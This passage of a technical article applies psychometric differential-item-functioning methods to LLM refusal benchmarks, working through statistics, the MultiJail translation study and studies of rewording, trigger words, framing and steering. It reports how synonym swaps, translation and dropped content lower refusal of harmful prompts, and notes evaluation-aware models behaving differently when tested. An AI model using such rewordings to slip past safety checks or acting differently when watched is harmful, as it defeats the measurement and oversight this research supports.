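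common odds ratio = Σ(AD/N) / Σ(BC/N) = 8.225 / 3.225 = 2.55

A model with an even chance of refusing the original would therefore have only a 28% chance of refusing the rewording.

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American organisation that develops exams, puts the odds ratio on a scale called delta:

delta = −2.35 × ln(2.55) = −2.20

Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková (2026) give the usual cutoffs in *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning*. A delta with an absolute value below 1 is negligible, and one with an absolute value of 1.5 or more is large. The effect here is well into the large range.

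The next step is to check whether chance could produce such a result. If the wording made no difference, the refusals in each band would split evenly between the two groups on average, so the original would get 10, 14 and 18 refusals, or 42 in all. It got 47. The test compares this excess of five with the variance expected from chance, which for each band is

V = (A + B)(C + D)(A + C)(B + D) / (N²(N − 1))

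The three variances are 2.56, 2.15 and 0.92, which add up to 5.64. The test statistic is then

chi-square = (|47 − 42| − 0.5)² / 5.64 = 3.59

Subtracting 0.5 is a continuity correction, which accounts for counts being whole numbers. The corrected statistic is just below the 3.84 required for significance at the 5% level, with a p-value of 0.058. Without the correction, the statistic would be 4.43, with a p-value of 0.035.

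The official ETS class depends on significance as well as size. Under the rule in *What is the information in the DIF analysis output?*, an item with a p-value above 0.05 is in class A (little or no DIF), whatever its odds ratio. Without the continuity correction, the same prompt would move to class B (moderate DIF). It could not reach class C (large DIF), because the whole 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio would have to lie above 1.53 or below 0.65, and here it runs from about 1.07 to 6.1. Zwick (2012), in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*, found that the rule for class C often misses DIF even in large samples.

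### The trouble with small pools of models

If a rewording really had an effect this large, a test with 120 models would detect it only about half the time. With 240 models and the same proportions, the chi-square would be 8.1, which is clearly significant. Reaching class C would take about 350 models. These figures assume the models are independent.

Few safety studies have as many as 350 models. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) fitted curves to six benchmarks, using between 29 and 82 models for each. Even the largest pool used by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had only 192.

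Safe models also provide little information because they refuse almost everything. In the worked example, only four of the 40 models in the most cautious band complied, and that band contributes less than a fifth of the variance. On one benchmark in the study by Spagliardi and colleagues, 67 of 77 models gave safe answers to more than 95% of the prompts. Most bands of such models would resemble the most cautious band in the example, or include no models that complied.

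Looking only for large effects doesn't prevent false alarms in small samples. Cichrová and colleagues simulated tests with up to 10,000 respondents. In samples of 200 or fewer, the tests wrongly flagged about 5% of the sound items, and four in five of those false alarms counted as large. This happens because only a large estimated difference can reach significance in a small sample, whether or not the difference is real. Missing the threshold in such a sample is equally weak evidence that a prompt is sound, so researchers should report the odds ratio with its interval, not just the effect-size class.

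Using a paired design can help more than adding a few models. Suppose all 120 models answer both wordings and refuse each at the same rate as before. If 28 models refuse only the original and 8 refuse only the rewording, McNemar's test, applied to models instead of prompts, gives a p-value of about 0.001. Putting both sets of answers into the Mantel-Haenszel table would be wrong, because that test treats all the answers as independent.

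### Changes that depend on how cautious a model is

Mantel-Haenszel works best when the odds ratio is similar in every band, and it can miss non-uniform DIF entirely. For the flatter wording in the earlier example, the odds ratio is 0.37 at θ = −1 and 2.72 at θ = 1. With equal numbers of models at the two levels, the pooled odds ratio is exactly 1.

Logistic regression can detect both kinds of DIF. Let s be the matching score, centred on its average, and let g be 0 for the original wording and 1 for the new one:

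log-odds of refusal = β₀ + β₁s + β₂g + β₃sg

If β₃ is zero, the log-odds change by β₂ at every level of caution, which is uniform DIF. Otherwise, the change depends on the score, and the DIF is non-uniform. If s measured θ perfectly, the earlier "harder" wording would have β₂ = −0.75 and β₃ = 0, while the flatter one would have β₂ = 0 and β₃ = −1. The researcher first compares the fit with and without β₃ and, if β₃ adds nothing, removes it and tests β₂ the same way. Multiplying β₂ by 2.35 puts uniform DIF on the ETS scale, so the harder wording has a delta of −1.76, also a large effect.

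Non-uniform DIF, where an item's discrimination differs between groups, is harder to detect than uniform DIF. Across all their simulated conditions, Cichrová and colleagues found that logistic regression missed 24% of the items with uniform DIF and 47% of those with non-uniform DIF. They recommend using effect sizes for non-uniform DIF only with at least 500 respondents. This matters for refusal tests, because in the mathematics problems studied by Dhar and colleagues, discrimination was less stable across languages than difficulty was.

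Lord's chi-square, another common test, compares fitted curves instead of matching on a score. The researcher estimates an item's discrimination a and difficulty b in each wording, puts both sets of estimates on a common scale, and weighs the differences against their standard errors. Suppose a falls from 1.5 to 1.0 and b rises from 0 to 0.5, with standard errors of 0.3 for each a and 0.2 for each b. If the errors are unrelated,

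chi-square = 0.5² / (0.3² + 0.3²) + 0.5² / (0.2² + 0.2²) = 1.39 + 3.13 = 4.51

With two parameters under test, the test statistic must reach 5.99 to be significant, so even these sizeable changes could be due to chance. In practice the errors in a and b are correlated, which the full formula takes into account. If the same models answered both wordings, the test must also allow for errors that correlate across wordings.

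### Why anchors are needed

All these methods rely on anchor prompts because the answers alone can't distinguish a shift shared by every prompt from a change in the models' caution.

A wrong assumption about one prompt can change the conclusions about all the others. In an example from Wallin and Huang, adapted here to refusal, five prompts have equal discriminations. Translation doesn't affect the first three, but it raises the log-odds of refusing the fourth by 0.6 and the fifth by 0.8. The models' average caution stays the same. The table compares these effects with what a researcher would find by wrongly using the fifth prompt as the anchor.

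| | True change in log-odds | Estimate with prompt 5 as the anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Prompt 4 | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| Prompt 5 | +0.8 | 0 |
| Average caution of the models | 0 | +0.8 |

The predicted answers are exactly the same in both columns. But the wrong anchor makes the models seem more cautious in translation, makes three sound prompts look faulty, and completely hides the fault in the worst prompt.

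Some comparisons don't depend on the anchor. In both columns, prompt 5 rises by 0.8 relative to prompt 1. Without an anchor, a researcher can therefore tell that the two prompts have moved apart, but not which of them moved.

When nobody knows which prompts are sound, one can assume that most of them are. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items*, choose the explanation with the smallest total change, ignoring signs. In the table, they would choose the first column, where the total is 1.4, over the second, where it is 2.6. If the prompts have equal discriminations, this rule works whenever more than half of them are free of DIF. If translation had instead raised prompts 3, 4 and 5 by 0.8 each, the rule would wrongly treat those three as sound and the first two as changed.

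Nearly half of the mathematics problems in Dhar and colleagues' tests of ability showed differential item functioning (DIF), so it isn't safe to assume that most translated prompts are sound.

### Choosing anchors

When testing paraphrases, the researcher can leave the anchor prompts unchanged and reword only the prompts under test, as in the example with 120 models. Changing the language usually affects every prompt, so the researcher has to judge which ones still work the same way. It is best to choose them before seeing the results, with help from native speakers, and to prefer plain requests without idioms or local references.

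Many researchers instead use the data to choose anchors, by purification. They start with all the items, remove those that show DIF, recompute the matching score from the rest, and repeat until the set stops changing. Zwick found that this improves detection when most of the DIF goes in one direction, but can worsen it when DIF in the two directions is balanced. She still advises it when the likely pattern is unknown. However, Chen and colleagues explain that several items with DIF can hide one another and make items without DIF appear to have it. Wallin and Huang add that a set of anchors can stop changing without being invariant.

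Using only a few anchors makes the common scale imprecise, but adding more raises the chance of including a faulty prompt. Ordinary p-values are no longer reliable if researchers use the same answers to choose the anchors and to test the other prompts. Researchers should repeat the analysis with several plausible sets of anchors and be wary of any prompt that shows DIF under only one of them.

### Testing hundreds of prompts

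If none of 400 prompts has DIF, testing each at the 5% significance level will still flag about 20 by chance. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning* warns that when only around 5% of items are flagged, many of the flags could be false.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 100 prompts, each p-value has to be below 0.0005, which requires a chi-square of about 12.1. In the worked example, reaching that value would take about 350 models.

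The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 times its rank divided by the number of tests. The prompt with that p-value and all those ranked before it are flagged as showing DIF. For example, if the tenth smallest of 100 p-values is 0.004, it passes because its limit is 0.005, and at least ten prompts are flagged. The procedure is meant to keep the expected share of flags that are false at or below 5%, rather than to avoid any false flag, so it suits a search for prompts to inspect by hand.

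Both methods need accurate p-values, which standard formulas may not provide for a small pool of related models. Stewart and colleagues avoided those formulas for HarmBench by simulating the cutoff, but their simulation still treats the models as independent.

### The MultiJail study

Zhang and colleagues searched MultiJail for prompts whose difficulty changes with language. The dataset has 315 English prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, with translations into nine languages. They tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, most of them at four sampling settings from nearly predictable to very random, for 61 configurations in total. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in every language, producing 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 scored the responses from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted 4 and 5 as safe.

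They chose ten answers per prompt using the earlier simulation, in which single answers largely obscured a known factor. Ten was a compromise between accuracy and cost, and it still leaves much noise. If a model refuses a prompt half the time, its refusal rate over ten answers has a standard error of 16 percentage points. Single answers would be especially risky in Javanese, Bengali and Swahili, where the models' answers varied most between attempts.

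Collecting more answers from the same models doesn't make up for having too few models. On average, two configurations of the same model differed by only 0.044 in estimated caution, while configurations of different models with similar overall scores differed by 0.465. Using only one configuration of each of the 16 models gave almost the same results. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a sign of robustness, but it also means that the other 45 configurations added little information about how models differ.

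#### The terms of the model

For configuration j, prompt i and language L, the probability of a safe answer is

P(safe) = σ(α(i) · [(θ(j) + δ(j,L)) − (β(i) + γ(L) + τ(i,L))])

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ(j) | The configuration's general tendency to answer safely |
| δ(j,L) | How much that tendency changes in language L |
| β(i) | The prompt's difficulty in English |
| γ(L) | A change in difficulty shared by all prompts in language L |
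| τ(i,L) | A further change for this prompt in language L, which is its DIF |
| α(i) | The prompt's discrimination, the same in every language |

In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero. Suppose a prompt has α = 2 and β = 0, and a model has θ = 1. The model answers safely 88% of the time in English. In a language where δ = −0.1, γ = 0.2 and τ = 0, the rate falls to 80%. If τ is 0.5 instead, the rate falls to 60%, and the extra 20-point drop is specific to this prompt.

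The formula doesn't fully solve the problem of shared shifts. Zhang and colleagues interpret γ as how hard a language is to process and δ as a change in a model's safety. But raising γ and every model's δ by the same amount leaves all the predictions unchanged. In the example, δ = 0.1 with γ = 0.4 also gives 80%. The data can show that one model's safety falls more than another's in Swahili, but dividing the average fall between the models and the language depends on the other assumptions built into the fit.

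#### How the study chose its anchors

Anchors separate γ from τ. Purification left no anchors because no suitable prompt passed in all ten languages. Zhang and colleagues therefore used their own rule: they kept prompts with safe-answer rates between 5% and 95%, computed Lord's chi-square between English and each other language, and took the 40 prompts with the lowest average chi-square. They gave τ for these anchors a prior tightly concentrated around zero, rather than fixing it at exactly zero. For the remaining 275 prompts, they used a horseshoe prior, which pulls most values of τ towards zero but allows a few to be large.

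This method is partly circular, because Lord's chi-square needs a common scale, which the anchors are supposed to provide. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on simulated data in which they knew which prompts had DIF. The table shows what percentage of the 40 chosen anchors were faulty.

| Prompts with DIF | DIF balanced in both directions | All DIF in one direction | DIF resembling the real estimates |
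|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 25% | 0.9% | 8.1% | 8.8% |
| 40% | 2.4% | 33.8% | 17.3% |
| 50% | 4.2% | 60.4% | 27.0% |

The method works well when the changes cancel out or affect few prompts. When half of the prompts shift in the same direction, it does worse than choosing at random. The results in the last column are more reassuring, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on values of τ estimated with the same anchors being tested.

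In logistic regression on the real data, the anchors had a median chi-square of 20.0, compared with 51.8 for the other candidates, so they seem more stable. Their median is still far above the usual cutoff of 5.99, though repeated answers from the same models probably inflate it. The anchors also showed non-uniform DIF in three of the nine languages on average, which casts doubt on the assumption that α is the same in every language.

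The Mantel-Haenszel method was of little use here. For about a third of the combinations of prompt and language, some bands had too few answers to compute it. Where it did work, nearly every prompt fell into the ETS class for large DIF. Anchors should show less DIF than the other candidates, but their median delta was larger (3.94 versus 2.94). Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the method's instability, which is plausible, but then they can't use delta to support their choice of anchors.

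#### One dominant factor

Before fitting the model, Zhang and colleagues checked that the prompts measure one thing. The first eigenvalue was 7.4 times the second, well above the ratio of 3 that they required. The ratio was 3.3 on a second dataset, XSafety, which they call borderline.

The HarmBench prompts, by contrast, needed more than one factor, but both results can be right because the prompts and methods differ. HarmBench includes requests for copyrighted text and requests inside longer scenarios, while MultiJail consists mostly of short questions and requests about harmful subjects. A large first eigenvalue shows that one factor dominates, but smaller factors may still improve predictions, and Stewart and colleagues tested whether they do.

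The choice of models probably matters too. A quarter of the MultiJail configurations are versions of Grok, and some of these were far less safe than the rest. A large gap between a few related models and all the others can produce a strong first factor even if finer differences exist. Repeating the analysis without Grok would test this.

#### Models that are least safe in English

Of the 61 configurations, 22 gave harmful answers most often in English, although earlier research suggested that models are less safe in languages with little training data. The 22 are all 16 configurations of Grok, all four of DeepSeek and two of Claude's five. Six of the 16 models show this pattern when each is counted once.

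Most of the gap in Grok comes from the versions that don't reason before answering. They gave harmful answers 35.4% of the time in English and 18.8% in Bengali, compared with 10.0% and 6.8% for the reasoning versions. Zhang and colleagues read 300 answers from the configurations that were least safe in English. The English answers were detailed and compliant, while those in languages with less training data were short refusals, so the pattern isn't an artefact of the judge.

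On XSafety, English was the least safe language for 22 of 53 configurations, the same total as on MultiJail. The totals match by coincidence, since eight versions of Grok showed this reversal only on MultiJail and eight GPT configurations showed it only on XSafety. The reversal therefore occurs beyond MultiJail, but which models show it depends on the prompts.

#### Translation quality and outliers

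Translation quality explains only about 1% of the variance in τ. Automatic quality scores correlated with τ at about −0.10, and native speakers' ratings of 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali correlated with τ at only −0.01.

A few prompts can show large effects even when the correlation over all prompts is weak. The native speakers rated only 40 of the 945 translations as poor or unintelligible, too few to affect the overall correlation much. Those 40 had an average τ of 0.58, compared with 0.13 for good translations. Six of them were among the 50 translations with the largest τ, when about two would be expected by chance.

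In the most extreme case, with a τ of 8.2, a question about how to hot-wire a car became, in Bengali, a question about warming up a car. Another prompt, about drugging someone's drink, became a question about secretly drinking it. Answering the altered question isn't unsafe, but the scoring scale has no category for a harmless request. The judge marked more than half of the answers to the Bengali car question as unsafe.

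The same question accounts for seven of the 15 largest values of τ, each in a different language. It is also largely responsible for the high average for theft, one of the physical harms in which large values were found to cluster. Among the 100 largest values, the 18 for theft prompts average 4.0. Without those seven, the other 11 average 2.1, which is lower than in most other categories of harm.

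GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 prompts as harmless or mostly harmless even in English, so refusing them is not evidence of safety in any language. One of them asks how to stop criminals from using one's credit card.

Disagreement between judges correlated only weakly with τ overall (0.10). Among the 100 largest values of τ, however, judges disagreed 17.7% of the time about whether an answer was safe, compared with 9.8% for the rest. Scoring errors may therefore explain some of the outliers.

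#### Predictions, and the choice of reference language

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the model is useful by predicting answers they had left out of the fitting. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen safe answer gets a higher predicted chance of being safe than a randomly chosen unsafe one. For answers left out at random, the full model scored 0.94 and the same model without τ scored 0.89, so the prompt-specific changes capture a real pattern.

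For a developer whose models were left out entirely, each prompt's average safety rate in each language was a better predictor than the full model, scoring 0.86 against 0.83. Anyone who only wants to predict which prompts will get unsafe responses from a new developer's models may not need the more complex method.

The list of flagged prompts also depends on the language chosen as the reference. Zhang and colleagues refitted the model nine times, replacing English with each of the other languages in turn, and compared the lists of the 100 largest τ values for each pair of references. The average overlap, the number of shared entries divided by the number of distinct entries across both lists, was 0.38, so two lists typically shared about 55 entries. When only the random seed changed, they shared about 90.

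The list of flagged prompts has to change somewhat with the reference language, because τ is zero by definition in that language and no prompt can be flagged there. An overlap of 0.38 is about 21 times what chance would produce, but it is too low to treat the list as a fixed set of faulty translations. A large τ in Thai means that the prompt changed relative to English, so the English version may be the unusual one. Prompts that stay on the list under several reference languages are the best to inspect first.

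## Finding the cause by controlled rewording

A flag for differential item functioning shows that a prompt behaves differently in a new wording, but not why. Sometimes reading the prompt is enough to find the cause, as with the Bengali question about warming up a car. More often the two wordings differ in several ways. The new one may drop an alarming word, ask for something milder, look more like an exam question or be harder for the judge to score correctly. To find out which of these differences matters, researchers change one feature at a time and compare the versions on the same model.

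### Building matched pairs

The simplest matched pair is a prompt and a copy with one edit. Any edit can change an answer, so a good design adds a control edit that should not affect refusal, such as replacing a neutral word with a synonym. Suppose a model refuses a set of prompts 80% of the time, 65% after the edit under test and 78% after the control edit. Of the 15-point fall, 13 points are due to the feature under test and 2 to editing in general.

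A controlled rewording must change one thing about the prompt and keep everything else the same. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), which compares refusals for lack of knowledge with refusals on safety grounds, requires both prompts in a pair to have the same action, object and sentence type and a similar length. The unsafe version also can't include extra detail, such as a note of urgency, because that would be a second difference.

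A refusal test also needs pairs of prompts that share a topic but differ in harm. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), both prompts in a pair name the same event or institution, but one asks for a factual explanation and the other asks the model to persuade people of something harmful. The paper also puts dangerous-sounding words in harmless contexts, such as "attack" in an analysis of an election campaign. A model that refuses the harmless prompts too is probably reacting to topic or vocabulary.

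Crossing the two kinds of change gives four cells. Let h be 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, and let s be 1 for alarming wording and 0 for plain wording:

log-odds of refusal = β₀ + β₁h + β₂s + β₃hs

Here β₁ is the effect of real harm in plain wording, and β₂ is the effect of alarming words on harmless requests. The effect of alarming words on harmful requests is β₂ + β₃, which should be close to zero in a test of whether models refuse harmful requests.

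Individual verdicts can change while the totals stay stable, as happened with Gemini 2.5 Pro, so researchers should count changes in both directions. Zhou and colleagues compared each rewording with the original and found a significant change in unsafe compliance in only six of 20 comparisons, mostly a decrease. Yet between 5% and 13% of the requests, depending on the model, got a safe answer in the original wording and an unsafe one in at least one rewording. When the researchers reworded 250 harmless prompts in the same way, the models refused 6% to 18% of them in at least one rewording after answering the original. Rewording therefore seems to make verdicts less stable in general, although the harmful and harmless prompts were not matched.

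Some refusals come from the provider's filter rather than the model. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the two. On the harmless prompts of OR-Bench-Hard, the filter blocked 17.4% of requests to Claude Opus 5, and the model declined a further 6.2%. Rewording these prompts to learn which words affect the model would therefore mostly have tested the filter.

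### Alarming words and real harm

Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, filled the four cells with existing prompts. Kwon took the harmful prompts from AdvBench and sorted them by whether they contained trigger words from a list fixed in advance. The harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program), came from XSTest, and the ordinary instructions came from the Alpaca dataset. The table gives refusal rates for Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 120 prompts in each cell.

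| | Alarming words | No alarming words |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100% | 100% |
| Harmless | 59% | 8% |

Real harm clearly affected refusal more than vocabulary did, because the model refused every harmful prompt without trigger words but only 59% of the harmless prompts that sounded alarming. That 59% is 51 points higher than the refusal rate for harmless prompts without alarming words. Kwon notes that this gap is an upper bound on the effect of alarming words, since the two sets of harmless prompts come from different datasets.

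Kwon also fitted a logistic regression, which gave coefficients of 5.12 for harm and 2.20 for alarming words. But when a model refuses every harmful prompt, the best-fitting coefficient for harm is infinite. The 5.12 presumably depends on a penalty in the software that keeps estimates finite, so the ratio of the two coefficients means little.

Kwon then repeated the comparison on SmolLM2-1.7B, which refuses harmful requests less reliably. It refused 66% of the harmful prompts with trigger words and 59% of those without. Kwon calls this a real but small effect of keywords. With 120 prompts per cell, however, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −5 to +19 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The two cells also contain different requests, which may explain part of the gap.

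### Why a ceiling can pass for invariance

Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 100% of the harmful prompts in both cells, but this is weak evidence of invariance. Even a large shift in log-odds barely changes a refusal rate that is already close to 100%, as in the earlier steering example. If a rewording raises the difficulty of an item with a = 1.5 by one unit, the refusal rate falls from 99.8% to 98.9%, which is about one fewer refusal over 120 such prompts.

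A model that refuses all 120 prompts could still have a true refusal rate as low as 97.5%. If its true rates under two wordings were 99.9% and 97.5%, they would differ by 3.2 in log-odds. A shift of that size would take another model from refusing half the time to refusing 4% of the time.

In a second example, *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained models to refuse harmful requests and then had GPT-4o remove the harm from those requests while keeping the harmless parts. One of the resulting requests was for the steps to access an office filing cabinet and retrieve documents "legally and securely". GPT-4o then rewrote each harmless request at three levels, each further from that request. Level 1 paraphrased the filing-cabinet request, level 2 dropped "legally", and level 3 kept only the question of how to obtain documents safely from an office. The table shows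 how often the trained models refused. Some models learned only from refusals, and others from a mixture weighted 20% to refusals and 80% to helpful answers.

| Wording | Llama 3, refusals only | Llama 3, mixture | Llama 2, refusals only | Llama 2, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | 100.0% | 71.4% | 94.7% | 66.9% |
| Level 1 | 100.0% | 70.6% | 94.4% | 66.1% |
| Level 2 | 99.6% | 64.3% | 92.0% | 62.3% |
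| Level 3 | 96.4% | 45.4% | 61.9% | 31.7% |

Across the four wordings, the figures fall by 3.6 points in the first column and 26 points in the second. In log-odds, the second fall is 1.1 and the first is probably at least as large, so the small point change in the first column doesn't mean the wordings are equivalent.

Where refusal rates were not already near the maximum, paraphrasing alone made almost no difference, and refusals fell most when the rewording dropped content. Refusals fell at level 2 even though dropping "legally" should, if anything, make a request more suspicious. This fits Xue and colleagues' explanation that training ties refusal to the harmless parts of the training requests as well as the harmful ones. The near-zero effect of paraphrasing may not hold for other models. Before any of this training, Llama 2 refused 22.2% of the harmless requests and 16.6% of their level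 1 paraphrases.

To avoid the ceiling, a researcher can choose prompts and models with room to move in either direction.

### Adding and replacing single words

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, edited prompts one word at a time and tested eight open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters. In one experiment, they used the model's activations to find the word most closely tied to refusal, then replaced it with a synonym that has no harmful associations. This lowered refusal by 3 to 28 percentage points on harmless prompts that the models had refused. Replacing a neutral word changed refusal by at most two points, so editing a word doesn't by itself explain the drop.

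They made the same kind of replacement in harmful prompts from OR-Bench and in XSTest's contrast prompts, which resemble its harmless questions but ask for something harmful. In a separate experiment, they only added an unrelated alarming word to the end of 130 harmful prompts that the models refused fairly rarely. The table gives the changes in percentage points. The last column comes from a second judge, which checked whether the answers to the OR-Bench prompts were harmful.

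| Model | Refusal, word added | Refusal, word replaced (OR-Bench) | Refusal, word replaced (contrast) | Harmful answers, word replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | +10 | −15.7 | −16.4 | −1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | +38 | −19.5 | −17.8 | +2.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | +37 | −11.4 | −24.2 | +1.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +46 | −9.1 | −21.4 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +49 | −7.6 | −24.2 | +0.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +29 | −22.6 | −30.8 | +4.1 |
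| Gemma-4-E2B | +18 | −12.4 | −21.4 | +2.1 |
| Phi-4-mini | +11 | −17.4 | −25.8 | +1.2 |

It is unclear from these results whether larger models depend less on single words. Among the Qwen models, the effect of replacing a word in the OR-Bench prompts shrinks from 2 billion parameters upwards. On the contrast prompts it doesn't shrink, and the effect of adding a word is greatest in the largest model. A ceiling effect may explain part of the conflict. In the experiment with added words, the 27-billion-parameter model began with a refusal rate of 22%, so the rate had plenty of room to rise. But each model already refused its OR-Bench prompts, and a model that refuses a prompt by a wide margin can lose much of that margin and still refuse.

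Refusals fell much more than harmful answers rose. In Phi-4-mini, refusals fell by 17.4 points (13.5 when scored by the second judge), while harmful answers rose by 1.2. Most of the new answers were therefore neither refusals nor harmful, as in the tests in African languages.

Some of the edits probably made the request milder. Two language models that had no part in the editing checked whether each pair still asked for the same thing. They accepted 58% and 71% of the replacements in harmful prompts, but 81% to 97% of the neutral-word edits. Refusal still fell on the harmful pairs that both models accepted, so wording did have an effect, but the fall was only 1 to 10 points, compared with 8 to 23 on all pairs. No people checked the pairs, and the researchers report no neutral-word control for the harmful prompts.

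For about a quarter of the harmful OR-Bench prompts, the researchers found no synonym for the alarming word that kept its meaning without the harmful association. The word names the harm in these prompts, so replacing it can't produce a plainly worded version of the same harmful request. Leaving these prompts out narrows what the test covers.

Adding a word can also change the request. In another test, adding alarming words to the end of harmless prompts raised Qwen3.5-4B's refusal rate by 37 percentage points. The researchers had meant to change only the surface wording, but in 98.6% of its refusals the model treated the added word as part of the request.

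### Framings that change more than the frame

Changing a prompt's framing usually changes several features at once, which makes it harder to isolate the one responsible for an effect. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026) asked models to recommend local businesses and professionals, a harmless task, in several wordings. In one arm of the study, models never refused when the prompt asked for a list. When it asked for advice or about trust, they refused 64% to 84% of the time for doctors and nursing homes, but never for restaurants. Varying both the wording and the subject showed that asking for advice isn't enough to cause a refusal, and that the effect depends on what the advice is about. A single average, such as the 31% refusal rate for doctors, would hide this.

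Bedoui, Greene and Cherkaoui (2026), in *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions*, tested framing on a larger scale. They wrote 653 messages about mild emotional difficulties, put each in five further framings, and sent them all to seven models. They measured how often an answer read more into the message than it said, for example by suggesting a psychological cause. The design problem is the same as for a refusal score, though the measure is different. For each framing, the table gives the kind of change made in the paper's sample prompts and the effect on the odds of such an answer, calculated from the published coefficients.

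| Framing | Odds compared with the plain message | What the sample prompt changes |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 6.1 times | Becomes a clinical note about a patient |
| Epistemic | 3.1 times | Says the user is trying to understand the cause |
| Role | 2.8 times | Says the user wants psychologically informed guidance |
| Liability | 2.2 times | Adds a worry about relationships and daily life |
| Institutional | 1.03 times (could be chance) | Mentions a mental health support setting |

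Gemma-9B gave such answers to 35% of the plain messages and 96% of the documentation versions. (One sentence in the paper calls the documentation rates lower, but its coefficients and appendix show that they were the highest.)

Bedoui and colleagues describe the versions as having the same underlying intent, but most of the sample prompts add something that could justify a different answer. A user who wants to understand a feeling invites interpretation, and a clinical note has a different speaker and perhaps a different reader. The institutional framing adds little beyond a setting and had almost no effect on average. The audit is good evidence that these framings change behaviour, but weak evidence that models respond inconsistently to the same request. Distinguishing inconsistency from a reasonable response to added information would take smaller changes, such as putting the message in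 the third person without clinical language, then adding the clinical language without changing the grammatical person.

Rewording a prompt can also change its framing by making it look more or less like a test. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a special symbol to its answers when it took a prompt to be an evaluation. On HarmBench, the symbol appeared in 5% of answers by default, 94% when the system prompt described the exchange as an evaluation, and 0% when it stated the opposite. Format also mattered. On another safety benchmark, SG-Bench, the symbol appeared in 1.5% of answers to the original prompts and 19% of answers to the multiple-choice version. The symbol indicates that the model recognised a test, not that it refused, and Donnelly and colleagues cite mixed evidence on whether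 recognition affects behaviour. Models that mention being tested often behave more safely, but adding or removing such remarks had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. To isolate this framing, researchers can vary only the label. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) presents the same task either as a named psychology experiment or as routine work. It uses both framings with textbook and invented content, since a model may recognise the textbook version without any label.

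### Differences inside the model

Matched pairs show which edit changes an answer. Comparing a model's activations on the two prompts can help show where in the model the change arises. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, start from an approximation. If two prompts produce activations that differ by Δh at some layer, and g is the gradient of the log-probability of the next token with respect to those activations, then

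Δ log p ≈ g · Δh, and so |Δ log p| ≤ ‖g‖ · ‖Δh‖

to the same approximation. The output can therefore differ greatly only if the activations differ, the output is sensitive to them, or both. The approximation is good for small differences. In Llama-3.2-3B, however, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones, so the bound is only a rough guide.

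To test this idea directly, they then ran one version of a multiple-choice question, overwrote its activations at one layer with those from an equivalent version, and let the remaining layers run. In Qwen1.5-4B, the log-probability of the correct answer differed between the two versions by an average of 2.49 without the intervention. Overwriting at a quarter, half and three quarters of the model's depth reduced this difference to 1.66, 1.06 and 0.73. At three quarters, the typical gap in probability had shrunk from a factor of about 12 to about 2. The difference fell in all 11 models they tested, and it fell more when they overwrote deeper layers.

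Liu and Chu conclude that the difference in activations causes the sensitivity to wording. Their intervention shows that the effect of the wording passes through the activations they replaced. But copying in activations from an entirely different question should also pull the output towards that question, so the experiment can't separate the effect of wording from the effect of meaning. Some of their templates differ in meaning, since only three of the 12 include an instruction to reply with a letter. The models were also small (at most 4 billion parameters), and the task was not refusal.

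For refusal, the closest evidence comes from Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, who measured how far each replaced word moved the activations along a direction linked to refusal. Across harmless prompts, the size of this movement correlated with the change in refusal, with coefficients from 0.31 to 0.80 depending on the model. A measure like this might reveal the effect of a rewording even when the refusal rate stays at 100%, if the measure has no ceiling of its own. Kwon's classifier, which estimates from activations how likely a prompt is to be harmful, gave the harmful prompts average scores of 0.983 with trigger words and 0.982 without. These scores can't exceed 1, so they leave almost as little room for a difference as the refusal rates do.

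## Testing steering effects across phrasings and framings

Overwriting activations helps show where in a model an effect of wording arises. Steering instead adds a fixed vector to the activations, and the researcher measures how much the behaviour changes. Repeating this in several wordings gives two numbers for each wording, the level of the behaviour without steering and the change per unit of steering strength. These correspond roughly to an item's intercept and loading, so the levels of invariance can also help interpret steering effects.

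None of the steering studies described here fits the full series of invariance models to its data, so their results are only indirect evidence about invariance.

### Four wordings of one prompt

For one prompt in one wording, the simplest description of the response to steering is a straight line:

log-odds of the behaviour = intercept + slope × α

Here α is the steering strength, the intercept is the log-odds without steering, and the slope is the steerability. Suppose a vector is meant to make a model refuse more often. The table compares its effect at α = 1 in a base wording and three rewordings.

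| Wording | Intercept | Slope | Refusal, unsteered | Refusal, steered | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −1 | 2 | 27% | 73% | +46 |
| A | 0.5 | 2 | 62% | 92% | +30 |
| B | −1 | 0.6 | 27% | 40% | +13 |
| C | −1 | −0.4 | 27% | 20% | −7 |

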